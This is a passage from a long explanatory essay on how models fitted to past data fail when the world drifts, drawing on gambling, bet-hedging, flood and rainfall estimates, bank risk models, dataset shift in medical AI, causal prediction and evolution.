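The gain identity also describes how fast money grows when a gambler reinvests all of it. Kemp and Bettencourt restate John Kelly's 1956 result that, at fair odds, the long-run growth rate equals the mutual information between the gambler's signal and the outcome, minus the growth he loses because his beliefs don't match the true probabilities. That loss is zero if he understands his signal perfectly, and his money shrinks if the loss exceeds the mutual information.

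Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on the states of a series of separate switches, and before each bet the gambler sees a copy of the switch's state that is four steps old. He is 99% sure the copy is still correct, so he puts 99% of his money on the state it shows and 1% on the other. A correct copy multiplies his money by 1.98, and a wrong one leaves him with 2% of it. In the long run he loses about a tenth of his money per bet, and a typical run of 100 bets leaves him with roughly 1/44,000 of what he started with. A gambler who split his money 83 to 17 would gain about 26% per bet from the same copies.

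But the overconfident gambler's expected wealth rises by 64% with every bet. Both statements are true, because a few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the expected wealth. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) illustrates the difference with two horses that are equally likely to win. One returns three times the stake and the other returns half of it. Staking everything on the first horse maximizes the expected return, but the gambler is ruined as soon as the other horse wins. His chance of surviving ten races is less than one in a thousand.

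Populations of organisms also grow by multiplication, so the same mathematics applies to them. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann consider organisms that live for one year and must develop into one of two types before they know what the year will be like. Only the type that suits the year reproduces. A lineage that always produced the type with the better odds would therefore die out in the first unfavourable year. Over many generations, selection favours lineages that produce the two types in the same proportions as the two kinds of year occur, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging.

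Suppose a plant has one type of seed for wet years and another for dry ones, and each plant of the right type leaves four offspring. In the ancestral climate, nine years in ten are wet, and nine seeds in ten are of the wet type. If the plants could predict the weather perfectly, the population would quadruple every year, a growth rate of 2 bits per year. Uncertainty about the weather reduces this by 0.47 bits, the entropy of the climate, to 1.53 bits.

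If the climate drifts until wet and dry years are equally common but the seeds stay the same, the entropy rises to 1 bit and the loss from mismatch to 0.74 bits. Growth falls to 0.26 bits, which still means the population grows by 20% a year. If the drift continues until nine years in ten are dry, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits because the new climate is as predictable as the old one. But the loss from mismatch rises to 2.54 bits, so growth falls to −1.00 bits and the population halves every year, while a plant with the opposite mixture of seeds would thrive.

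Rivoire and Leibler give the general formula for this kind of model:

growth = growth with perfect foresight − H(X) + I(X;Y) − mismatch cost,

where X is the state of the environment and Y is a cue about it that the whole population perceives. They also report a theorem that a population with a negative long-run growth rate is certain to die out. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, apply the decomposition to each hereditary type separately. They treat a type as a probabilistic forecast of its environment, so its growth is the largest possible rate minus the entropy of the environment and the divergence of the forecast from the truth. Selection then favours the type with the smallest divergence. In their main analysis the environment's frequencies stay fixed, so the best type remains the best. When the frequencies drift, the divergence rises again, and the population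 dies out if this continues for long enough and no better-adapted type is present or arises in time.

### When information and growth are not equal

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, the value of a cue equals its mutual information with the environment only when an organism of the wrong type leaves no offspring. If the wrong type leaves half as many offspring as the right one, and the two kinds of year are equally common, a perfect forecast carries 1 bit of information but adds only 0.42 bits of growth a year. Mutual information is then only an upper limit on the cue's value. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) gives the same limit for models without inheritance.

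The harm is also limited. If the right type leaves four offspring and the wrong type two, a population made up entirely of the wrong type would grow only 1 bit a year more slowly than a perfectly matched one, and no sequence of wet and dry years could make it shrink. An outdated model can cause extinction only where the wrong type leaves too few offspring to replace itself.

Information can also add more to a population's growth than any one organism's signal carries. Suppose every plant senses the coming year for itself and is right 90% of the time, independently of its neighbours. Each plant's signal carries 0.53 bits, but the signals add 0.85 bits to the population's growth, because 90% of the plants are right every year and the population never has a bad one. If all the plants shared one signal of the same quality, they would sometimes all be wrong, and the signal would add only 0.53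 bits. Rivoire and Leibler prove the general result, which has no counterpart in their comparison with finance because there one investor decides for every pound.

They find another exception when organisms inherit a record of earlier conditions. The mutual information between the full histories of signals and environments then overstates the signals' value, because it includes information from later signals about earlier environments, which arrives too late for the organisms to use.

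Some information has no value for growth. Rivoire and Leibler give the example of the positions of distant stars, which could increase the entropy of a description of the environment without affecting any offspring. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) describe simulations in which researchers added noise to a foraging agent's food sensors. The agent survived as long as before until the noise passed a threshold, after which survival declined steadily. Some drift therefore does not harm the user, like the change in spammers' typefaces. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) find that information and a normalized measure of fitness rise together, provided that the overall frequencies of environments and types stay fixed. A drifting climate violates this condition because it changes the frequencies of environments.

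Whether the logarithm applies depends on how losses combine. Bergstrom and Lachmann's organisms all face the same year, as a herd does in a drought, so a bad year multiplies the whole population by a small number. Predators mostly take one animal at a time, and those losses average out within a generation. The losses of a gambler who stakes a fixed £1 at even odds on every copy also add up instead of multiplying. With copies four steps old, he earns 66p per bet on average, however overconfident he is. For him the copy is worse than none only if it is wrong more than half the time, which never happens in the flipping world. Overconfidence in an old model is most dangerous where losses compound or where even one failure is unacceptable.

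### How a small shift multiplies rare events

Engineers and banks use models of the past to decide how much protection to buy against rare disasters. Drift affects these rare events much more than ordinary ones. Suppose each year's highest water level follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose mean rises while its spread stays the same. The table gives the new yearly odds of exceeding levels that used to be rare.

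| Old odds in a year | Mean up by half a standard deviation | Mean up by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4.6 | 1 in 2.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 209 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,560 | 1 in 305 |

The rarer the event, the more the shift multiplies its probability. If the mean of a normal distribution rises by d standard deviations, the probability density at a level z standard deviations above the old mean grows by a factor of exp(dz − d²/2), which increases exponentially with z. Someone who builds a house just above the old 100-year flood level expects a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. The chance rises to 64% if the mean shifts by half a standard deviation, and to 95% if it shifts by a full one.

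This change barely affects an average score. After the half-deviation shift, using the old bell curve adds an average of 0.18 bits a year to the log loss, or 0.03 bits if the forecaster predicts only whether the water will exceed the old 100-year level. A statistician comparing log losses would need many years to notice, and meanwhile floods would come more than three times as often as the builder had planned for. The gain identity weighs every bit equally, but a flood does far more damage than a slightly wet spring.

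A wider spread has a similar effect. If the standard deviation grows by 10% and the mean stays the same, the 100-year level becomes a 58-year level. These numbers assume a bell curve. In distributions with heavier tails, where extreme values are already more common, a shift in the mean increases their frequency by a much smaller factor. The shape of the tail matters in practice because more disasters than expected can mean either that conditions have changed or that the tail was always heavier than the model assumed.

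### Bank risk models in August 2007

In August 2007, early in the credit crisis, Goldman Sachs announced that its flagship Global Equity Opportunities hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses should occur if daily losses followed a bell curve. A loss of 3 standard deviations or more should occur about once in three years of trading, one of 4 about once in 126 years, one of 5 about once in 14,000 years, and one of 25 about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

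Dowd and colleagues ask, with some sarcasm, whether investors would prefer their managers to be incredibly unlucky or just incompetent. They do not consider distribution drift, which would be another explanation.

The drift would have to be enormous to explain a move of 25 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation had grown to five times its old value, the same move would be 5 standard deviations and, under a bell curve, would still happen only once in 14,000 years. For it to happen one trading day in 44, the standard deviation would have to grow to 12.5 times its old value. Markets do become much more volatile in a crisis, so higher volatility could explain part of the surprise, but hardly all of it.

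The other possible explanation is that the bell curve never fitted the losses. Dowd and colleagues dismiss the objection that real losses have fatter tails, arguing that it makes no practical difference whether the probability is 3 in 10¹³⁶ or 3 in 10³⁶. But they chose the second figure as an illustration and did not derive it from a fat-tailed distribution. One common alternative is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which the probability of exceeding a large loss falls roughly with the cube of its size. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it produces a 25-deviation loss about once in 300 years of trading. A bank could plan for that risk, though several such losses in a row would be much rarer if the days were independent.

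*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the underlying argument about an earlier collapse, that of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. At least two of the fund's partners called the cause a 10-standard-deviation event. The book compares this to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where the result may be better evidence about the ruler than about the table. By Bayes' rule, an event that is nearly impossible under one model but only unusual under another is overwhelming evidence against the first. If the alternative is the t-distribution above, someone who initially favoured the bell curve at odds of a billion to one should, after such an event, favour the t-distribution at odds of more than ten billion to one.

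This argument shows that the model was wrong on the day of the loss, but not when it became wrong. A bell curve that had suddenly widened would also explain the loss. Testing the model on data from its own period would show whether it was already wrong then, but Viniar identified neither the model nor the period. Still, the history that Dowd and colleagues recall includes the crash of 1987 and the failure of 1998, and any record long enough to include those years already contained losses that a bell curve practically rules out. The models therefore probably had the wrong shape from the start, and the turmoil of 2007 made the error much more expensive.

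### Flood design from old rainfall records

A "100-year storm" has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Engineers estimate its size from past rainfall and build drains, bridges and dams to cope with it. This method assumes that rainfall is stationary, meaning that the probability of a storm of a given size doesn't change over time. *Stationarity Is Dead*, a 2008 article in *Science* by the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and colleagues, argued that climate change had undermined this assumption and that water managers should no longer rely on it by default.

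This drift is visible in rainfall data. Sommer (2026), in *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps*, cites the US National Climate Assessment's finding that the most extreme storms around the Great Lakes now drop 45% more rain than in the 1950s. Warmer air holds more water vapour, so storms have more rain to release. The Indiana state climatologist, Beth Hall, told Sommer that a 100-year event of 20 years ago might now be a 50-year event. In a bell-curve model, a rise in the mean of only 0.27 standard deviations would double the yearly chance of such an event from 1% to 2%.

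Old design values can also be wrong for reasons other than climate change. Even in a stable climate, 60 years of perfect readings from one place would have a 55% chance of containing no storm as heavy as the true 100-year storm. The engineer has to extrapolate from smaller storms, and one exceptional storm can later change the estimate a lot.

Texas shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. For decades, most local authorities there took their estimates of the 100-year storm from an atlas that the US Weather Bureau published in 1961. In 2018 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) replaced those values with Atlas 14, which raised the estimates by 30 to 40% in the region west of San Antonio. That region flooded again in July 2026. KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026) reports that the four-day rainfall in Uvalde and Sabinal, two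 towns there, ranked as a 1,000-year event even under the federal estimates. The rain that caused the Guadalupe River flood of 2025 had also ranked as a 1,000-year event.

The experts KEDT interviewed blame both drift and a poor fit. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a risk management firm, says historical accounts of floods suggest that the danger was always greater than the models showed, and he also sees signs of a changing climate. John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, says that climate change should produce higher values, but that better measurements and modelling may explain part of the unusually large increase west of San Antonio. Around Houston, much of the increase came from adding a few enormous storms to the record, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Neither expert estimates how much of the increase is due to drift.

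Atlas 14 raised the 1961 rainfall estimates across most of Texas, which suggests a common cause. If short records had been the only problem, new data should have lowered the estimates about as often as it raised them. Drift is the obvious explanation, and it is consistent with the fact that warmer air can hold more moisture. But there are other possible explanations, because one large storm affects many gauges at once, and a flaw in the 1961 methods would have pushed the estimates in the same direction everywhere.

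Frequent news of 1,000-year storms is weaker evidence of drift than it seems. WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026) explains that Cincinnati has 19 categories of such storms, with durations from five minutes to 60 days, and each has a 0.1% chance every year. For example, 4.83 inches of rain in three hours qualifies there, and so does 7.46 inches in a day. Also, among 1,000 places with independent weather, the probability that at least one has a 1,000-year storm of a given duration in a given year is 63%, even if the climate is stable and the estimates are perfect. Repeated storms in one small region are stronger evidence, but a region that people single out after two disasters is not a random sample.

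Engineers designing new drains and bridges need to know whether short records or drift is the main problem. They should add as many old observations as they can find, including the historical floods that Berg mentions, if the main problem is short records, but if it is drift, those observations pull the estimate back towards a climate that no longer exists. A better-shaped curve would have removed much of the banks' error, but even a perfect description of Texas rainfall before 1961 would probably underestimate rainfall today.

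NOAA's next set of estimates, Atlas 15, will cover the whole country and account for both how much storms have already intensified and how much more climate scientists expect them to intensify. Sommer reported in mid-August 2026 that a preliminary version was due by September.

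## Which changes in the world break a model

A rainfall estimate concerns one quantity and how often it takes each value. Most models connect two, an input x that the user can observe and an outcome y that he wants to know, such as the wording of a message and whether it is spam. Their joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of x and y, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

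P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each outcome for a given input. In the other split, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(x|y) is the probability of each input for a given outcome.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A clinic's patients may get older, for example, while the risk of a stroke at each age stays the same. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but still produces the same symptoms. Concept shift, often called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x), the rule linking x to y. The definitions overlap, because label shift usually changes P(y|x) too. When a disease becomes rarer, it also becomes a less likely explanation of any given symptom. The distinction is still useful, because a user needs far less new information to correct for label shift than for concept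 shift.

### Unfamiliar inputs, new base rates and false rules

Covariate shift does not harm a model that contains the exact rule for every input. Most models only approximate the rule, most closely where the old inputs were common. Suppose that y = x² exactly and that the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6. Its error never exceeds 1/6 in that range, so a user might well mistake it for the true rule. At x = 3, it predicts about 2.8 when the answer is 9, an error of about 6.2.

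If the inputs move to the range from 2 to 3, the best line becomes 5x − 37/6, which is again off by at most 1/6 in that range. An analyst who refits the line to each new set of inputs would see its slope rise from 1 to 5 and might conclude that the rule had changed, although y has equalled x² throughout.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) point out in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* that a good fit to old data guarantees nothing about inputs those data never contained, unless the modeller adds assumptions. Their example is a model that learned to recognize land use from satellite pictures of the early 2000s and may struggle with modern architecture.

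Even someone who knows the exact rule can make more errors after covariate shift, if the new inputs are harder. When more of a clinic's patients have borderline symptoms, a doctor who knows the true probabilities will be wrong more often. Nobody else could do better, because her probabilities still match the true ones and only the unavoidable entropy has risen.

Label shift can make a medical test's positive results much less reliable. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 people of whom 20% are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 40 of the 800 who are healthy, so a positive result is right 82% of the time. If the disease becomes rarer and only 1% of people are ill, then among 10,000 people the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A positive result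 is now right only 15% of the time, although the test's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

A doctor who continues to interpret the results at the old prevalence would now do better without the test. By the gain identity, the test provides 0.033 bits of information per patient, but her outdated probabilities lose 0.117 bits. She therefore loses 0.084 bits more per patient than a colleague who skips the test and gives everyone a 1% chance of being ill. To fix this, she only has to replace the old starting odds of 1 to 4 with the current odds of 1 to 99, because a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.90/0.05, or 18, at any prevalence.

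Concept shift has no general correction of this kind, because the rule can change differently for every input. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. When hospitals adopted more sensitive troponin tests, the meaning of a detectable level changed. A model trained on the older tests now applies a rule that no longer holds, and training it on more records from those tests would only fit it more closely to that rule. The same happens to models that use diagnostic codes when doctors redefine a disorder, as they did with autism in the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual.

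Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Finlayson and colleagues also list an urban hospital that takes over rural practices, which mainly changes the inputs. Another of their examples is a chest X-ray model that did poorly at hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia. Different rates alone would be label shift, but different types can also change what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

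### An upper limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that covers all these shifts at once. It applies to models that sort inputs into two classes, and it compares the model with a set of rules from which the modeller could have chosen, such as all straight boundaries between the classes. Apart from a correction for finite samples, it states that

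new error ≤ old error + divergence + λ.

The old error is the share of old examples that the model gets wrong. Any two rules in the set disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new inputs, and the divergence is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of old error and new error that any single rule in the set achieves.

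The proof starts from the fact that the model can be wrong on a new input only where the best joint rule is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most the divergence. On old inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The model's error on new inputs is therefore at most the sum of its error on old inputs, the divergence, and λ, which is the best joint rule's error on old inputs plus its error on new ones.

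For the medical test, let the model be the rule that everyone with a positive result is ill. At the old prevalence it was wrong for 6% of people. Positive results have since fallen from 22% of all results to about 6%, which gives a divergence of 16 percentage points. No other rule based on this test has a smaller total error across the two periods, so λ is the model's old error of 6% plus its new error of 5%, or 11%. Adding the old error, the divergence and λ gives a limit of about 33%, while the true new error is 5%. The limit is loose here, and it is partly circular because λ already includes the new error. The overall error is also a poor measure of the damage, since it fell from 6% to 5% while most positive results became false.

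A modeller can estimate the divergence without knowing any new outcomes. She trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using only classifiers that separate the inputs on which two of her rules disagree from those on which they agree. If the best one mislabels 30% of the old inputs and 30% of the new, the estimate is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 40 percentage points. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is zero. Ben-David and colleagues prefer this measure to the usual distance between distributions, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples. The usual distance also counts changes that affect none of the rules, such as new typefaces in spam when every candidate filter ignores typefaces.

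Estimating λ requires new outcomes. Suppose a model classified the old data perfectly, and the new inputs occur with the same frequencies as the old. The model remains perfect if every input keeps its outcome, but is always wrong if every outcome has reversed. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so the first two terms are zero in both. But λ is zero in the first case and 100% in the second, because any rule that is right about an input's old outcome is wrong about its new one. Without new outcomes, the modeller can't tell which case she is in, however many new inputs she collects.

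Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some rule does well in both settings. This is reasonable in their example of a spam filter for a new user, since people mostly agree about what spam is. But when the world has drifted, the model's user often wants to know whether this assumption still holds.

A few new outcomes help a great deal. For example, the new user might mark some messages as spam. Ben-David and colleagues derive how much weight those messages should get relative to the much larger old collection. In a test on classifying text sentiment, an intermediate weight worked better than using only old data, only new data, or counting every example equally.

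*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested whether newer records without outcomes could improve predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. A model trained on records from 2008 to 2010 did worse on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019 than on those from its training period. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. The researchers then used an adaptation method to train a model on records from 2008 to 2016, plus 1,500 newer records without outcomes. It did about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way on the 2008 to 2016 records alone. This is consistent with a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, which records without outcomes couldn't reveal, but the result would be the same if the inputs had hardly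 changed.

### Shift measured in bits

Federici and colleagues express the same problem in terms of mutual information. They mix old and new examples and let t record which period each one came from. The size of the shift is then the information that an example gives about its period, and it splits exactly into two parts:

I(x,y;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t|x).

The first part, I(x;t), is the covariate shift, since it measures how much information the input alone gives about the period. The rest is the concept shift, the information the outcome adds once the input is known. For the medical test, with equal numbers of old and new patients, the total is 0.083 bits. About 0.041 bits come from the change in how often the test is positive, and 0.042 from the change in what a result means. By this measure, the pure label shift in this example is about half covariate shift and half concept shift.

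Concept shift also sets a minimum on the total loss from mismatch that any single model has across the two periods. If half of the examples are old, that total is at least twice I(y;t|x). Suppose the input completely determines the outcome in both periods, but the rule reverses between them. The concept shift is then 1 bit, so the total loss is at least 2 bits. A forecaster who always says 50% reaches this minimum, with a loss of 1 bit in each period. A forecaster who stays 99% sure of the old rule, like the user of the reversed switch, has a much larger total loss, almost all of it in the new period.

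A modeller can't avoid the minimum error, but she can influence how much of it falls in each period. Federici and colleagues suggest leaving out the parts of the input whose relation to the outcome has changed, so that the model fits the old data less well and the new data better. Discarding information blindly can make predictions worse, because the discarded part may be the one whose relation to the outcome would have lasted.

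### The sepsis alert at Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, describe the episode as an extreme case of dataset shift. They say the pandemic changed the patient population, which altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis so much that the software raised spurious alerts.

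The relation between fever and bacterial sepsis can change even if sepsis and Covid work as before. Suppose that 30% of feverish patients without Covid have bacterial sepsis, but only 5% of those with Covid do. If Covid patients go from none to half of all patients with a fever, the share of feverish patients who have bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17.5%. The type of shift depends on which variables the model uses. This is only covariate shift if the model's inputs include Covid status, but if they include fever and not Covid status, the rule for predicting sepsis from those inputs has changed.

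The measurements are less conclusive than the letter. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report that Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first Covid case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

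Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. Even if none of those patients would have triggered an alert, their absence could have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase must have come from the patients who were in hospital, many of whom were more seriously ill than usual and may have needed more alerts. Wong and colleagues did not check how many alerts were correct, so their counts do not show whether the alerts were true ones about sicker patients or false ones caused by a changed rule. Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, mentions sicker patients and dataset shift as possible reasons in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

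The software was also inaccurate before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The algorithm missed two thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms, and drift in 2020 can't explain those errors. The case is good evidence that a hospital's patients can change within weeks, but it doesn't show that an accurate model became inaccurate.

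### Do causes outlast correlations?

If some relations survive drift better than others, a modeller could rely only on the more durable ones. One long-standing idea is to predict an outcome from its causes and ignore its effects. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) gives the example of a model that predicts a disease from its symptoms, which implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on those symptoms. A new drug that suppresses coughing would change the relation between coughing and the disease, but not how the disease's causes produce it.

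*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states that if a model includes all direct causes of an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those causes stays the same however the other variables change, provided that nothing intervenes on the outcome itself. The paper uses this principle to find causes. Its method takes data from several environments, such as experiments under different conditions, and tests whether each set of variables has the same relation to the outcome in all of them. It keeps only the variables that belong to every set that passes. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, a gene's activity varied more after researchers disabled other genes, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis took a second gene's activity into account.

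The guarantee can fail if the model omits a direct cause or uses indirect causes in place of direct ones. The main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variables influence the outcome and that the outcome doesn't affect its own causes. The environments have to differ, because in data from a single environment many sets of variables pass the test and the method may identify no causes at all. Ruling out changes to the outcome itself is especially restrictive for someone worried about drift, because a new treatment that makes a disease milder at every level of its known causes would break the causal model too.

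A lasting relation may also be less useful than a fragile one. Suppose the severity of a disease equals a patient's exposure plus random noise, and a symptom equals the severity plus further noise, with both noise terms independent, Gaussian and of variance 1. Forecasting severity from exposure alone gives an error variance of 1, while averaging exposure and symptom gives 0.5. If the symptom later becomes less reliable and its noise variance rises to v, the error variance of the average becomes (1 + v)/4. Dropping the symptom therefore improves the forecast only if v exceeds 3. At v = 9, for example, the average has an error variance of 2.5.

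In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained only on features they selected as causes of the outcome with models trained on all available features. They used real data for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with several domains for each task. The models with all features were more accurate in every task, in both the original domain and the new one. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the new domain. Special methods for causal learning did no better than ordinary models with the same causal features.

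*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features showed concept shift, while some other features were stable. On this reading, the experiments did not test whether causal predictors generalize better, because the assumptions behind that claim did not hold in the data. This defends the theory but does little to help someone choose features. If she must first check that each feature has a stable relation to the outcome, she can use that check to decide which ones to keep, and knowing which features are causes adds little.

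Other methods look for stable relations directly. Invariant risk minimization trains a neural network to find features from which the same classifier is best in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses data with both stable and unstable features. If there are no more environments than unstable features, a linear model that uses only the unstable features can have a lower training error than the best stable model. If each past year is an environment and 50 unstable features vary independently, a modeller would need more than 50 sufficiently different years to avoid this.

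Even a correctly identified stable relation may be the wrong one to use for prediction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that several predictors can be invariant across all environments, and that the one that performs best in training may do poorly in an unseen environment.

Federici and colleagues compared such methods on pictures of handwritten digits, which they coloured so that colour was a strong clue to the label in training but misleading in the test. In the original version, where only the colours depended on the environment, two different definitions of stability both helped. The first requires the label to have the same distribution given the features in every environment, and the second requires the features to have the same distribution given the label. Only the first worked when some digits were more common in some environments, and only the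 second worked when some labels were. IRM ended up far from the best solution in two of the three versions. A modeller must therefore know something about how the world changes to choose a method that protects against the change.

### Accuracy today and accuracy later

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, ask which kinds of neural network hold up best as their data age. They conclude that the features that add most to a model's accuracy during the training period are the first to lose their value. They used three collections of dated examples:

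- 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, with the task of predicting whether the pupil was labelled male or female
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, with the task of predicting the star rating from the text
- titles and abstracts of papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv from 2000 to 2025, with the task of assigning them to seven subject categories

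They divided each collection into periods of a year, or half a year for the reviews. For each cutoff, they trained a model on all examples up to that period and tested it on held-out examples from that period and from each later one. They repeated this with about 20 models per collection. They define decay as the difference between the average score at the cutoff and the average score in later periods.

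On the yearbook portraits, convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate at the cutoff and had some of the largest drops in accuracy afterwards. A small fully connected network, whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, lost the fewest points. The last column of the table, recalculated from these scores, shows each model's loss as a share of its original advantage over guessing, which would be right about half the time.

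| Model | Accuracy at cutoff | Accuracy later | Points lost | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Small fully connected network | 69% | 62% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S (pretrained) | 80% | 71% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S (pretrained) | 66% | 58% | 7.9 | 50% |

The convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the small fully connected one, but its initial advantage was more than twice as large, so it lost a slightly smaller share of it. Holzinger and Colletti advise considering the planned time between retrainings when choosing a model, since the most accurate one at first is often the least robust. On these averages, however, the convolutional network was the most accurate of all 21 models both at first and later.

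The average for later years gives more weight to models with early cutoffs. A model with a cutoff in 1905 contributes up to 103 years to it, while one with a cutoff in 2012 contributes a single year. Models trained only on the earliest portraits had seen few examples and did little better than guessing, so part of the apparent decay reflects how little they had learned. Results for a single cutoff avoid this problem. With a cutoff of 1944, the convolutional networks lost 17 points and the fully connected ones 12, while the pretrained models, which look comparatively stable in the overall averages, lost 21. With a cutoff of 1978, most models were more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself.

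The reviews support the claim better. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, fitted the training period more closely than simple networks that ignore word order. When that period ended in early 2014, the recurrent networks' squared error on later reviews rose by 0.24, reaching 1.10, while the simple networks' error rose by 0.12, reaching 0.99, so the simple networks became the more accurate of the two. When the training period ended three years later, the recurrent networks' error again rose more but stayed lower, at 0.79 against 0.82. As with the symptom in the earlier example, a feature that is becoming less useful can still be worth using unless it drifts very far.

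The study does not identify the features responsible. Maps of which pixels mattered most show that one convolutional network relied mainly on the eyes after training on portraits up to 1970, whereas the fully connected network used the whole picture. Holzinger and Colletti infer that sharp local details go out of date faster, but they did not test them separately. The networks also differed in size, and the smallest versions of several types lost less than the larger ones, so size may explain part of the pattern.

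There was no such pattern on the scientific papers. Apart from two pretrained models that lost 6.5 and 7.3 points, every type of network scored about the same at first and lost roughly 3 points. The score is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a paper from a given subject above one from outside it. For both the papers and the reviews, all the networks trained on text received it after processing by RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers left unchanged. Even a network with a cutoff in 2000 therefore relied on a model that had learned from text written years later. A model built entirely from old text would probably have lost more.

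## Instincts and bodies fitted to ancestral environments

Natural selection fits organisms to their environment without anyone choosing the training data. Suppose the lizards in a desert differ slightly in colour, and hawks tend to overlook those closest to the colour of the sand. The overlooked lizards leave more young, which inherit their colour, and after enough generations nearly every lizard matches the ground. If someone then covers the sand with a lawn, the lizards are still sand-coloured, and their descendants can turn green only if greener variants arise and the hawks overlook those instead.

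### The genome as a record of past worlds

A zoologist who had never seen a desert could learn something about it from a desert lizard's skin. Dawkins (2017), in *The Genetic Book of the Dead*, extends this idea to the whole animal. He compares adaptations to keys and ancestral environments to locks, which an expert could reconstruct from the keys. Webbed feet, for example, point to a life in water. Most adaptations are in the genes and the chemistry of cells, and biologists can't yet interpret them.

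The genetic record of ancestral environments covers many periods, but recent ones influence it most. A Galápagos giant tortoise is best fitted to the islands, but its smaller ancestors lived on the South American mainland. Earlier ancestors were sea turtles, which descended from land tortoises of the Triassic period, which descended from fish. Dawkins likens the tortoise's genome to a palimpsest, a manuscript whose older text has been written over. In his later book *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024), he doubts that the newer text always overrides the older.

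An adaptation's age does not show whether it is out of date, because an old adaptation lasts if later environments also favoured it. Adaptations to gravity are among the oldest that land animals have, and they still work, whereas a much younger adaptation to a particular food can fail within a few generations.

Dawkins admits he doesn't know how to read most of the record. He suggests measuring as many features as possible in unrelated mammals that live in water, such as whales, otters and water shrews, and having a computer find what they share. Researchers could do the same for mammals of deserts, trees and burrows. He reports only one actual reading, in which a colleague inferred from Dawkins's own genome that his ancestral population had shrunk sharply about 60,000 years ago. This is an estimate of population size and gives little information about the conditions his ancestors lived in.

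### How much information a sequence holds

Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, propose a way to measure the record in bits. Their physical complexity is the amount of information a genetic sequence holds about its environment. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, applies the same formula to proteins:

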